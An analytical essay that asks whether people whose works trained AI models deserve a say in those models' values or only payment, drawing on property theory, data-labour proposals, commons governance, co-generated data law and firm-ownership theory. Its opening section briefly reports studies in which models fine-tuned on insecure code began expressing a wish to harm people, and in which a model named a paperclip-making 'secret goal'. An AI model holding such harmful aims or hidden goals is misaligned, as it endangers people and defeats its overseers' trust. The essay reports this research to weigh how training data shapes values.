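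The evidence that training works shape a model's values is strongest for the concepts the model uses. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They cite research on patterns of activity inside models. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, a pattern that drives broadly harmful answers also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. The three authors work at Anthropic and are unsure how complete their theory is. They also warn that patterns from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look better than it is. Still, it would be surprising if a model trained on human writing did not use human moral concepts.

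There is moderate evidence that the works in a training set shape a model's default attitudes, mostly those about how an AI behaves. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged it. In the trading experiment, documents about the charter also raised compliance with two rules that post-training never demonstrated, from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model. The evidence suggests that a model's priorities come mainly from post-training.

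How far this applies to a contributor depends on what she made:

- **Literature** is a likely source of concepts, because a model can't predict a novel well without tracking what the characters believe and want. Science fiction may also supply default attitudes about AI. Neither Tice and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues removed human-written novels as a group and measured the change, so the effect of a thriller with no AI in it is unknown.
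- **Journalism** about AI was presumably among the text that Tice and colleagues filtered out, and some of their artificial documents imitated news articles. They didn't measure the effect of each genre separately.
- **Code** can convey an attitude in some circumstances. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to express a desire to harm people. This broad effect disappeared if the user had asked for insecure code. But the researchers used the code as the assistant's own answers in post-training, which is very different from a programmer's work appearing in a pretraining collection.
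- **Forum posts** probably teach a model how people argue and what they care about, since it has to predict what each participant will write next. The experiments didn't isolate their effect on values either.

The evidence of influence is therefore strongest for people who write about AI, including science fiction authors and the researchers and bloggers who discuss its dangers. But even that evidence concerns large bodies of text, so it doesn't show what one work contributes or whose attitudes become a model's defaults.

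### Influence and authority

Even if better experiments found that novels shape a model's priorities, that alone wouldn't give novelists a right to direct the model. Similarly, a novelist whose book turns a reader against war gains no authority over how that reader votes.

The comparison between a reader and a model is limited. A reader is entitled to make up her own mind, but a model probably has no such right, and its developer directs it anyway. The example shows that influence alone doesn't give a novelist authority, but it leaves open whether the developer alone should decide the model's values.

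Giving contributors a say in proportion to their influence on a model's values would also produce odd results. Whoever wrote a few hundred decisive post-training examples might deserve more of a say than every novelist in the training set. People who wrote stories about murderous computers would gain a say because they had encouraged attitudes that Anthropic is trying to correct. Contributors who want a say need a reason beyond influence, such as that the developer depends on their work or took it without asking.

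## Why might contribution earn more than payment?

A developer can't pretrain a model without other people's work. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have offered several reasons why the developer might owe those people something, and most of these reasons can fairly easily justify payment. A claim to shape the model's values needs the further premise that supplying the work gives people some authority over those values.

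### Labour

The oldest argument comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. Someone who gathers acorns in a common wood mixes her labour with them and so makes them her property, at least where she leaves "enough, and as good" for others. A contributor could adapt the argument like this:

1. A writer owns her labour.
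2. Her labour went into her book, and the developer used the book to make a model.
3. Anyone whose labour goes into a thing owns part of it.
4. Part owners may help to decide what happens to the thing.
5. The writer may therefore help to decide how the model behaves.

If an author or artist owns part of a model, that alone entitles her to claim part of the proceeds. To claim a say in the model's values, she also needs the premise that part owners may help decide them.

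The standard objection is to the idea that mixing labour with a thing creates ownership at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea, so that its molecules spread evenly through the water. He asked whether he would then own the sea or have merely wasted his juice. A novelist with one book in a training set of trillions of tokens seems to be in much the same position.

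The comparison is somewhat unfair to the novelist, because tomato juice does nothing for the sea, while books as a whole make a model better. She also still has her novel after the developer trains on it. Nozick considered a version of Locke's argument that would help her, in which labour creates ownership by making a thing more valuable. But he asked why the labourer should own the whole thing and not just the value she added. Added value is an amount of money, so this version supports a claim to payment but not to authority.

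The notes in the European Law Institute's *Principles for a Data Economy* summarise model rules for European property law that cover more ordinary mixtures. If someone makes new goods out of another person's material, the maker owns the goods and owes the other person the value of the material. If goods from several owners mix inseparably but the mixture can still be divided into shares, the owners hold it jointly in proportion to what each put in. If owners combine separate parts and one is the principal part, its owner normally takes the whole and pays the others.

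Authors would prefer the rule on mingled goods, which makes contributors joint owners, because joint owners normally share decisions. But a model is much more like a manufactured product than a heap of grain, because nobody could measure out an author's portion and hand it back. These rules cover physical goods, so they offer only an analogy, but under the closest one, the rule on manufactured products, the developer would own the model and owe the author money.

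### Data as labor and data dignity

In 2018 several economists and technologists argued that everyone who uses the internet is doing unpaid work. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff, Diego Jiménez-Hernández, Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, criticises companies for treating data as a free by-product of their services and proposes treating it as the product of people's work. Eric Posner and Weyl developed the idea in their book *Radical Markets*. Lanier and Weyl called their wider proposal "data dignity" in a *Harvard Business Review* article, *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*.

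The reasoning is that people who produce data create economic value, but each of them deals alone with a very large company and can't bargain, so the terms will be bad unless they act together. Arrieta-Ibarra and his co-authors therefore want recognition for data work as well as pay, and organisations strong enough to stand up to the companies. Posner and Weyl imagine unions whose members could strike by withholding their data, while Lanier and Weyl want intermediaries that negotiate for their members and owe them a duty of loyalty.

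*Data Dignity*, a short statement from RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl started, most clearly moves from money to authority. It calls for democratic collective bargaining so that people can negotiate pay for their data and make "joint decisions controlling its use". A writers' union with this power could set a condition on use, such as refusing to license novels for a model that writes propaganda. But its members would help write a model's constitution only if they demanded that as a term of the deal and the developer agreed.

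Lanier applied data dignity to generative AI in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *There Is No A.I.* Suppose a model makes an animated film about talking cats in a world of oil paint. Under Lanier's proposal, the developer would trace the people whose work mattered most to that film, such as particular painters and voice actors, and would acknowledge and perhaps pay them. At first the system might leave out the vast number of people whose work contributed only to general skills such as grammar, though Lanier expected unions and guilds to bring more of them in later. Neither acknowledgement nor payment would give the painters any part in deciding which films the model should refuse to make.

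Many people will find it odd to call any of this labour. Typing a search takes almost no effort. Writing a novel is a better case, since it can take years and the novelist thinks of it as work. But she did that work for her readers and her publisher, long before the developer was involved.

A better defence of data as labor rests on bargaining positions rather than on whether producing data feels like work. Most people have to sell their labour, and an employer can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the job. The employment contract also leaves much to the employer's discretion. Internet users are in a similar position. Nearly all of them hand over data, no company notices when one person stops, and the company keeps the data for uses that nobody foresaw. Labour law addresses the imbalance at work by protecting unions and setting minimum conditions, so similar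 rules might help people who supply data. Giving people ownership of their data would do much less on its own, because they would probably sign it away on the company's terms, as they do now.

This is a good argument for letting contributors organise, though what they got would depend on what they asked for. The comparison with employment also fails in an important way. Employees can demand a say at work partly because a manager directs their days. A developer has open-ended control over what happens to a novelist's book but doesn't direct her day, so the closest equivalent would be protection against unwelcome uses of the book.

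### Wrongful taking

Other arguments start from developers' failure to ask permission. In *AI Art Is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. The argument is roughly that artists have a moral claim to the products of their labour, so developers stole that labour and wronged the artists by taking those products without permission for their own benefit. Since this is a moral argument, a court ruling that training is fair use wouldn't refute it.

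The argument's weak point is the assumption that using someone's published work always requires permission. Artists learn from one another's pictures without asking. Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* cites the writer Ian Bogost, who regards unpredictable uses of one's work as one of the pleasures of authorship. The writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed accepted that other writers would learn from them, but they thought a company's model was different. Both reactions are reasonable, and the argument is much stronger for an artist who objects than for one who agrees with Bogost.

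Suppose that the developer did wrong the artist. It could make amends with money, by removing her work, or by giving her a say.

Money makes up for the fee the artist never received. Removing her picture respects her refusal, but deleting it from a collection doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so the developer might have to retrain the model. *Copyright and Data Protection Rights in Co-Generated Input and Output* (Strowel and Schwamberger, 2024), part of a project of the international Global Partnership on AI, proposes principles for legislators on this problem. Its remedies for unlawful use include damages, injunctions and erasure. If the unlawful material can't be separated from lawful material, the principles would allow both to be erased only if the interests of rights holders or the public significantly outweigh the developer's. Courts would consider the claimant's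 share of the data, the harm to her and the environmental impact of retraining. The owner of one picture among millions would rarely pass that test, so she would usually get money instead.

A say in a model's values is very different from what an artist loses when a developer trains on her work and can't remove it. She loses control of her drawings, but she never had the power to decide how a chatbot speaks to a frightened patient. There is still some force to the argument that the developer should give her some control over the model because it can't give back control over her work. But if a builder steals timber and puts it into a house, he owes the timber's owner its value, and perhaps a good deal more as a penalty, but not a say in how the house is decorated.

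She could reply that if the developer had asked permission, she might have demanded a say in the model's values in return. She might have, but a claim based on a lost bargain needs some evidence of what she would have asked for, and creators rarely mention a say in values. A more promising argument is that people who have committed a wrong should also make sure they don't repeat it. On that ground, artists could reasonably expect seats on a body that supervises how the developer collects its data, since the wrong occurred in that collection, but they would have no part in setting the model's values.

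### The commons

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, treat the material on the internet as something people hold and look after together. They work at the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in its experiment with a publicly drafted constitution. Their "digital commons" includes Wikipedia, Reddit discussions, open-source software and news sites, along with the organisations and equipment that keep them running. They warn that AI models may fill this commons with unreliable text, and may also draw visitors away from it, which would give people less reason to contribute.

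A commons argument for a voice would run as follows:

1. Contributors create and maintain a shared resource.
2. AI developers depend on that resource and may damage it.
3. The people who sustain a shared resource should help to govern it.
4. Contributors should therefore help to govern the models that developers make from it.

The conclusion goes further than the premises, because governing a resource is different from governing what someone makes with it. Fishers who agree on catch limits for a bay have no say in how restaurants cook the fish. Similarly, contributors might set rules for scraping the web without gaining authority over how a model answers questions.

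The classic evidence about commons points in the same direction. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures, some of which villagers had managed successfully for centuries. Among other things, the lasting arrangements let most people affected by the rules take part in changing them. But those rules were about using and maintaining the resource. Her finding also concerned what makes such arrangements last, so it gives developers a practical reason to consult contributors, who might otherwise stop contributing, but doesn't show that contributors deserve a say.

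The successful groups Ostrom studied also had clear boundaries. Botero Arcila contrasts these groups with the "open access" commons that other scholars see on the internet, where everyone is equally free to use the material. If the web is an open-access commons, AI companies are presumably free to use it too, and calling it a commons helps them at least as much as it helps the contributors.

Huang and Siddarth's proposals are more cautious than the argument above. To deal with damage to the wider commons, they suggest groups that would monitor and audit AI companies, and a norm or rule that companies should put high-quality data back into the commons. They doubt that individual ownership would work for public web data, much of which nobody can trace to a particular person. They do suggest an ownership stake or "governance rights", but in return for newly supplied data, such as people's ratings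 of a model's answers or examples from experts, so a novelist whose book went into pretraining would get neither. Rewarding new data of this kind fits the experiments on training, in which a small number of post-training examples changed a model's priorities.

They also imagine a group of artists who train an image model on their own work, decide together how to run it, and make money from it. Those artists would control the model's behaviour, but their authority would come from building and running it as a group, and each would have joined on those terms.

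Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and propose a "Right to AI", which would give everyone affected by AI a right to help shape and govern it. They borrow the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who claimed that a city's residents have a right to shape it. They describe four levels of power, from consumers who fill in feedback forms to citizens who set a model's objectives and ethical limits. They also recommend local AI councils that would begin as advisers and might later make decisions.

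Mushkani and colleagues give four grounds for this right, and only one concerns contribution. For that one, they argue that data comes from social life but a few organisations control it, so communities should manage it as a shared resource. They cite Ostrom and suggest local data trusts and open boards to oversee data selection. The other three grounds are democratic legitimacy, justice for groups that training data represents badly, and people's ability to form their own views.

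The argument about democratic legitimacy directly supports a claim to authority. It starts from the principle that people should have some input into decisions that affect them. By that principle, a man who has never posted online but whose loan application an AI system rejects has the full Right to AI. A novelist has the same right, and her novels add nothing to it. Without the other three grounds, the point about producing data supports only collective control over datasets.

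### Co-generated data

The American Law Institute and European Law Institute, two private organisations that work on law reform, recommend rules for courts and legislators in their *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), whose notes include the rules on mixed goods. The principles define "co-generated data" as data that someone other than its holder helped to generate, for example through her own activity. That person may have a right to see the data, have errors corrected, make the holder stop using it or, exceptionally, take a share of the profits. Whether she has any of these rights depends on fairness, including the size of her contribution, her reasons for wanting the right, the holder's interests and any imbalance in bargaining power. The principles are not law, and existing copyright law prevails where the two conflict.

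In *From co-generated data to generative AI*, Massey, Simperl and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from data to the models themselves. They call generative models "co-generated technology" because nobody could make one without training data, though they concede that each input plays an "extremely small" part. The Global Partnership on AI commissioned the report and the OECD hosts it, but neither organisation's members approved it.

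Suppose an illustrator has put 400 drawings on a portfolio site to attract commissions. A developer trains an image model on them, and users start typing her name to get imitations. The image model Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion captioned pictures. In a set that size, her drawings would make up eight of every hundred million pictures.

She might lose immediately, because insignificant contributions don't count under the principles. But how specific a contribution is also matters, and her drawings are probably the main source for imitations of her style. According to the European Law Institute's commentary, a strong reason for wanting a right can also make up for a fairly insignificant contribution. If she gets past this stage, she could make four requests.

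| Her request | What she would need to show | Her chances |
|---|---|---|
| To see which of her drawings the developer holds | For example, that she urgently needs to establish the facts and that access wouldn't harm the developer | Uncertain, since the developer may claim a trade secret |
| To correct a caption that names her as the artist of somebody else's violent picture | More than insignificant harm, and a cost in proportion to it | Good for the dataset, poorer for a model already trained on it |
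| To stop the developer using her drawings | Significant harm, and a purpose inconsistent with the way she contributed | Fairly good for future training, if imitations are costing her commissions |
| To share in the profits | An irreplaceable or laborious contribution, exceptionally high profits, and no chance to bargain effectively | Poor if the developer is losing money |

Strowel and Schwamberger, whose principles apply the same approach to generative AI, are stricter about money. They would give the illustrator a share of profits only if a contract or statute provided for one. But they would let legislators create a right to credit in exceptional cases, where a developer has trained on an extensive collection of someone's work and the model can imitate a creative style, and she might well qualify.

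Contribution therefore earns her several rights besides payment, including the right to stop the use of her drawings, which is close to a consent claim. But if she also wants the model to refuse requests for sexual pictures of characters from children's books, in anyone's style, none of these rights helps her. Even if she withdrew her drawings, the developer could go on making such pictures.

The two institutes say their list is not exhaustive, so a legislature could add a right to take part in decisions. That would be a substantial change, because the existing rights let a person protect her own interests in particular data, while a say in the model's rules would give her power over how it treats everyone else. If she had helped to generate the model itself, as Massey and colleagues hold, she would have a better starting point. But the same report finds significant gaps in the rights of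 people who help to generate technology, and it doesn't establish that playing a tiny part in making something gives someone authority over it.

### People who contributed nothing

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that companies value data largely because they can use information about one person to learn about others like him. She rejects the idea that data governance is mainly a matter between a company and the person who supplied the data. In one of her examples, a company collects data on a man's tattoo, and the authorities use the resulting software to identify another man with a similar tattoo as a gang member. Even if the first man had consented and received a fair price, that would not help the second.

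Viljoen argues that data about some people gives companies and governments power over others. Those others can't protect themselves by withholding the data or selling it, because they didn't supply it. She concludes that decisions about such data need democratic institutions that can weigh everyone's interests. For the same reason, she criticises proposals to pay individuals for their data.

She was writing mainly about data on people, before ChatGPT existed, so applying her argument to creative work takes some extrapolation. It applies most easily to memoirs and forum posts. If hundreds of writers describe caring for a parent with dementia, a model trained on their accounts may draw on them to advise a woman who is caring for her father and has never published anything. Her father has an interest in that advice, but the writers can't speak for him when they license their work. The essayist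 in Gero and colleagues' study had a similar worry, fearing that someone could use their early writing against their community, which included people who hadn't written any of it.

Under Viljoen's argument, the essayist has a say as a member of that community, equal to every other member's. If the essays earned the essayist a greater say, the people with the most at stake might have less influence than people who happen to write.

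### Which of them support a voice claim

Locke's argument supports payment at most. Treating data as labor supports payment and collective bargaining, but contributors could win conditions on use or even a voice only by bargaining for them. Goetze's argument supports compensation, sometimes removal, and perhaps a role in supervising how developers collect data. Under the rules on co-generated data, a contributor can object and demand corrections, which is more than payment but less than a say in the model's values. The arguments from democratic legitimacy and from Viljoen do support such a say, but for everyone a model affects.

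Only the commons argument could give contributors in particular a say, and its scope is narrow. It works best for an identifiable group whose work makes up most of a particular model's training data and who agreed in advance to govern the model together, such as the artists Huang and Siddarth imagine. A general-purpose model is very far from that case, because it has many millions of contributors, most of whom never agreed to anything.

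## Why do suppliers usually get paid and not get a vote?

In ordinary commerce, a buyer pays a supplier for an input and then decides how to use it, even if the input is essential. A newspaper can't be printed without paper, but the paper mill has no say in what it prints. If this is the right way to treat suppliers in general, authors and artists have to explain why they should be an exception.

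AI developers' other suppliers make the objection stronger. No company could train a large model without chips and electricity. If supplying an essential input earned a company or person a say in a model's values, the chipmaker Nvidia would have a better claim than any novelist, because a developer can leave out one novel and still train the model. But few people want Nvidia to decide how a model should talk to a frightened patient.

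### The case for payment alone

The simplest reason suppliers get only payment is that a fair price settles the debt. A mill that sells paper to a newspaper is paid what the paper is worth, so neither side owes the other anything more. The mill could offer a lower price in exchange for influence over the editorials, but mills presumably prefer the money.

Another reason is risk. A company pays its suppliers agreed amounts, and its owners get whatever is left, which may be a fortune or nothing. It seems sensible for the owners to make the decisions, since they have the most to lose from a bad one. A novelist who receives $3,000 from the Bartz settlement keeps it whether Anthropic prospers or fails. If she voted for rules that drove away Anthropic's customers, other people would bear the loss.

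*Ownership and Organizational Form*, by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann (2006), supports this reasoning only in part. Hansmann defines owners as the people who have both the right to control a company and the right to its net earnings. He agrees that these rights belong together, since people who control a company but can't keep its earnings have little incentive to run it efficiently. But the owners needn't be investors. They are nearly always a group that also deals with the company in some other way, as lenders, employees, suppliers or customers, all of whom he calls its patrons. He describes an ordinary company, where people get votes in proportion to the money they put in, as a "capital cooperative". Investors are therefore suppliers too, and we need to explain why suppliers of money so often have votes when suppliers of paper don't.

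Hansmann's explanation is that ownership tends to go to whichever group makes the total cost lowest. If group j owns the company, the total is

Oⱼ + Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ

Oⱼ is the cost of ownership by group j, including the cost of supervising managers and making decisions together. Kᵢⱼ is the cost of dealing with group i by contract while group j owns the company, and the sum runs over all the groups. Contracts are costly for people the company can exploit, perhaps because it is the only buyer or because they can't check whether it keeps its promises. Long-term lenders are at high risk because managers could gamble with their money or pay it out to someone else. A paper mill is at less risk because it can sell a publisher a month's supply at a time and stop if the publisher doesn't pay.

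Hansmann doubts that risk explains much. Families own most of the farms that grow America's staple grains, although big corporations could bear the considerable risks far more easily.

He gives much more weight to the drawbacks of shared control. When a company has more than a few owners, they almost always come from a single group with very similar interests. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle one crop, such as cranberries, and give up the safety of selling several so that their members will agree. Owners with mixed interests spend longer arguing, and the best informed of them can steer decisions in their own favour. Contributors to a general-purpose model have very mixed interests. A crime writer and a children's illustrator might well disagree about how readily the model should describe a murder, and they would vote alongside millions of programmers and forum users.

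Hansmann's formula partly favors contributors. They face a handful of very large companies, can't see how those companies use their work and can't take it back, so leaving them to deal by contract is costly. But running a developer by a vote of millions of strangers would probably cost far more. Some patrons, such as people who give money to Oxfam for famine relief, are exposed to exploitation but too scattered to act as owners. Hansmann argues that the efficient solution for them may be a non-profit, which has no owners and can't pay its earnings to the people who control it. His theory therefore gives contributors a better argument for non-profit developers than for author-controlled ones.

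### Proposals that stop at consent and payment

Some of the most detailed legal proposals on creators' behalf would treat them much like ordinary suppliers. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose legislation that would let copyright owners opt out of AI datasets and make AI companies pay a levy for works they use without a licence.

An owner could opt out only after finding output that copied or closely resembled her work. She would send the evidence to the company, and the company would have to stop its model from producing such output or explain why it disagreed. The company might delete the work from its datasets, filter the model's answers, or attempt "machine unlearning", which aims to remove a work's influence from a finished model. These steps would change the model's output only to stop it copying her work. If a model learned from a thriller without reproducing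 it, the author would have no right to object.

Pasquale and Sun use the nearly 200,000 pirated books in Books3 to show that the levy could be worth collecting. A $5 million levy would come to at least $25 a book, and a $50 million levy to at least $250. The authorities could charge it every year or set it as a percentage of revenue. Even if creators received very little, Pasquale and Sun would still want companies to pay, partly because any transfer of money would reduce the industry's power over creators. This last argument is the weakest part of their case, because by their own figures $50 million is less than a thousandth of Microsoft's 2023 net income, so Microsoft could pay it and remain just as powerful.

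*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) goes further on consent. It proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training. Because the right would cover training itself, an author could refuse without first having to find that a model had copied her work. The right is meant to let copyright holders claim a share of the revenue, and Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to divide it reasonably because AI can learn from many sources. For the same reason, an author would find it hard to insist on unusual terms such as a say in the model's values, since the developer could probably license a similar work by someone else.

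### Where the comparison fails

With a learnright, a novelist would be in roughly the same position as the paper mill. Most creators are now much worse off than the mill, which agreed to sell, negotiated a price and can stop deliveries. They never agreed to anything or set a price, and a developer can't reliably remove a novel from a trained model. These creators aren't even patrons in Hansmann's sense, because patrons have a contract with the company.

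In *Fallacies of Corporate Analysis* (2020), David Ellerman distinguishes two ways in which people can protect themselves against a company's decisions. Negative control, in a market, usually means refusing to buy or sell, while positive control means taking part in the decision. He thinks negative control protects suppliers and customers better. When a phone manufacturer changes a design, the change affects people all over the world, who have no practical way to elect representatives but can buy a different phone. A seat on the manufacturer's board might do them little good anyway, since the other members could outvote them every time.

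On this view, the mill doesn't need a vote because it can refuse to sell. Most contributors never had an effective way to refuse, so this reason for denying suppliers a vote doesn't apply to them. But that alone doesn't entitle them to one. Ellerman argues that where something such as monopoly or a lack of information makes refusal ineffective, people should campaign for stronger competition and disclosure laws instead of seats on boards. For contributors, the equivalent would be something like a learnright and a public list of training works. These would be good remedies for future models, but they come too late for a book that an existing model has already learned from.

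The argument that a fair price settles the debt is also incomplete, because it assumes that somebody paid. If a developer took a book without paying, the argument shows only that the developer ought to pay.

Creators might add that, unlike steel suppliers, they supplied expression and judgement. This point has some merit, since training texts give a model moral concepts and probably some default attitudes. But people often sell their judgement without gaining control over the buyer. A freelance critic who sells a review to a newspaper doesn't set its editorial line, even though the newspaper is paying for her opinions. She can reasonably complain if an editor reverses her verdict and leaves her name on the review, but that gives her no authority over the rest of the paper.

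### Suppliers who do have a say

Farm cooperatives are the clearest case of suppliers controlling a business. According to Hansmann, members commonly receive votes and earnings in proportion to the value of the crops they supply, which is close to what a contributor might want from an AI developer. The cooperatives arose because many small farmers were selling to a few powerful buyers, as writers are now. But a wheat farmer's vote comes from her membership in the cooperative that sells her wheat, and it gives her no vote at the bakery that buys it. The equivalent for a novelist would be a vote in a writers' licensing body, or in a company that writers set up to train their own model.

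Franchisees often get a say because they depend on the brand. A shopkeeper who has fitted out a hardware store under a national brand can't easily switch to another, so the brand's owner could take advantage of him. In the United States, thousands of local shopkeepers protected themselves by jointly owning the brands they traded under. Many franchisees get only an advisory council, where they can comment on matters such as advertising but the franchisor usually decides. Visa began as a Bank of America business, and its growth was held back because other banks were wary of depending on it, so Bank of America sold it to them. Those banks had leverage because Visa needed them to join, but a novelist whose book has already been used to train a model has no such leverage over it.

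Film directors get a say in the finished film by contract. The right of "final cut" lets its holder decide which version the studio releases, and a few directors are successful enough to demand it. Under the Directors Guild of America's agreement with the studios, other directors can generally prepare a first version, which the studio may then change. A director contributes far more to a film than any novelist does to a general-purpose model, and her contribution is plain to see, but she still doesn't get final cut unless she bargains for it.

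German law gives employees a say in how companies are run, through a system called co-determination. Their representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff, although the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* (González-Ricoy and Magaña) cites a 2021 review that found that putting employees on boards had either no effect or a slightly positive but statistically insignificant one on productivity, profitability and companies' survival. This is good evidence that sharing control need not harm a company's performance. But employees are a fairly well-defined group who know the business, so the finding is weak evidence about sharing control with millions of contributors who have no inside knowledge of an AI company.

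### Why employees have a stronger claim

Arguments for giving employees a vote usually compare companies with states. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a business. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras likewise compare the power that companies and states have over people. Ferreras proposes a "bicameral" firm, in which investors and employees each have a chamber and major decisions need the support of both. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* identifies a risk of deadlock between the two chambers and suggests that ideas about a company's duties to everyone with a stake in it may help.

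Supporters of workplace democracy sometimes appeal to workers' contributions. Ferreras calls employees "labor investors". *Towards a Democratic Economy* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, questions why supplying capital should give anyone "dictatorial powers" over other members of a company who also make productive contributions. But this argument mainly criticizes investors' claim to rule alone, and if supplying money isn't enough to justify control, supplying novels probably isn't either.

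*Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) discusses the same comparison as a reply to people who think only suppliers of capital should have a say. Modern democracies don't give extra votes to citizens who pay more tax. A citizen has a vote because she lives under the laws. By analogy, an employee should have a vote because she works under the company's orders, regardless of how much she contributes.

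González-Ricoy and Magaña consider whether suppliers and other outsiders should share control of a democratic company. They reject a rule that would include everyone whose interests a decision substantially affects, because it would give votes even to the company's competitors and because it ignores the difference between affecting people and commanding them. They prefer to include the people subject to the company's orders and to protect outsiders separately. This counts against votes for suppliers but doesn't completely rule them out. Their argument concerns ultimate authority over the company, so a developer could still ask contributors for advice. Volkswagen and Allianz, where employees already hold nearly half the board seats, have begun to involve outsiders through measures such as councils and committees.

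Anthropic's engineers take orders from the company, and contractors who grade a model's answers are often in a similar position, but a novelist can write her next book without Anthropic's permission. Workplace democracy would therefore give a say to the people who carry out post-training well before it gave one to anyone whose work went into pretraining.

She may still have to live with the effects of AI. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. That argument, like Mushkani and colleagues' Right to AI, would give her no more say than anyone else.

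### Collective ownership of AI

A more radical response is to change who owns the developers. In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), the political scientist Markus Furendal considers measures ranging from state-run AI companies to public funds that hold shares in private ones. Only one of Furendal's four reasons for such measures starts from the training data.

Furendal thinks a licensing scheme could compensate artists with a traceable influence, such as Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy pictures had an outsized effect on early image generators. But most people's data is practically worthless by itself, so he treats the data as a commons that AI companies have enclosed, much as landowners once fenced off common land. In the 1790s Thomas Paine argued that society owed everyone a grant in return for the privatisation of land. Furendal's argument would likewise compensate people whether or not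 their own work was in a training set. He accepts that the argument requires only fair compensation, which a basic income might provide without changing who owns the companies.

Furendal also considers the objection that training doesn't use data up. An AI company may be more like a hydroelectric plant on a stream, which generates electricity but leaves the water for anyone else who wants to build one. He replies that the first companies had a uniquely cheap opportunity, because machine-made text is now filling the web and may put the news industry out of business. If he is right, they may owe more money than later arrivals, but that isn't a reason to give contributors control.

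His remaining arguments concern what AI may do in future. Automation could undermine the taxes that fund the welfare state. Decisions about AI may be too important to leave to people the public never chose, and he supports this argument with Dahl's comparison between states and companies. He finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where AI companies might become too powerful for elected governments to regulate effectively. A levy like Pasquale and Sun's wouldn't solve that problem, because the companies would pay it and still make the decisions.

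The argument from concentrated power doesn't depend on anyone's contribution to the training data. It would also apply to a company that had bought every word of its data at a generous price. Furendal does see a political use for appealing to contribution, since voters may resent a new tax but accept a dividend paid to the rightful owners of a commons. But those owners are the whole public, so a novelist would have the same share as anyone else.

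### What the objection leaves standing

The comparison with suppliers shows that providing an essential input does not in general entitle someone to share control of the result. Farmers, franchisees, directors and employees get their say on other grounds, and a rule based on essential inputs would give Nvidia a stronger claim than novelists. Contributors can still bargain for a say, as directors do, and a developer that agreed to give them one would have to honour the agreement.

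The case for paying suppliers without giving them a vote assumes that they sold willingly. Many contributors never agreed to a sale, so a say in the model's values could still be a remedy for them. They would have to show that it suits the wrong better than a role in supervising data collection. This remedy would also favour authors whose books a developer took without permission over authors who licensed theirs. A developer that had licensed every book in its training set would owe the authors no say unless they had negotiated one.

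## Can a contribution too small to notice ground a claim?

Developers can argue that if they removed one novel from the training text and trained the model again, nobody could tell the new model from the old one. On this argument, the novelist made no difference to the model, so she has no claim to shape its values.

A single novelist's share of a model's training text is so small that it seems to weaken her claim. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts the pretraining text of one recent model at about 12.5 trillion tokens. A novel of 100,000 tokens would be one part in 125 million of that, about the same share as a quarter of a second in a year. Several of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed guessed that individual payments would be too small to matter.

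In its reply brief in Kadrey v. Meta, Meta (2025) argued that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". It concluded that the authors' books had no significant value as training data, and that no market for licensing them could form. But *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists a deal in which HarperCollins licensed books for training at $5,000 a title, split equally between publisher and author.

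The objection that a work's contribution is too small to notice applies only to claims based on contribution. It doesn't answer a complaint that a developer took a book without permission, because that complaint doesn't depend on how much the book affected the model.

The argument also seems to prove too much, because a developer could repeat it for every book in turn and conclude that no author contributed anything, although there would be no model without the books and other texts. Meta itself told the court that language models need vast quantities of text. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the court accepted that models work better with more high-quality material. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he added that companies that really need copyrighted works will find a way to pay for them, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright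 Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*.

### Acts that make no difference on their own

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described several mistakes in what he called moral mathematics, including considering only the effects of each act by itself. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, because the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, and that the same reasoning applies to benefits. Similarly, if a model learns the same thing from a thousand novels, removing any one of them would make no difference, but together they taught it to the model.

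It is also a mistake to ignore effects that are too small to notice. Parfit imagined a large number of wounded men lying thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of people who each have a pint of water. They pour their pints into a cart, which carries the water to the men. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, which he wouldn't notice. But together the pints relieve a great deal of suffering, so each person has a good reason to add theirs.

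These examples show convincingly that a contribution can matter even if it is too small to notice. They don't show that contributors have a claim afterwards, because Parfit was asking what people ought to do. Someone who adds a pint does a good thing, but that doesn't give her a right to direct the driver.

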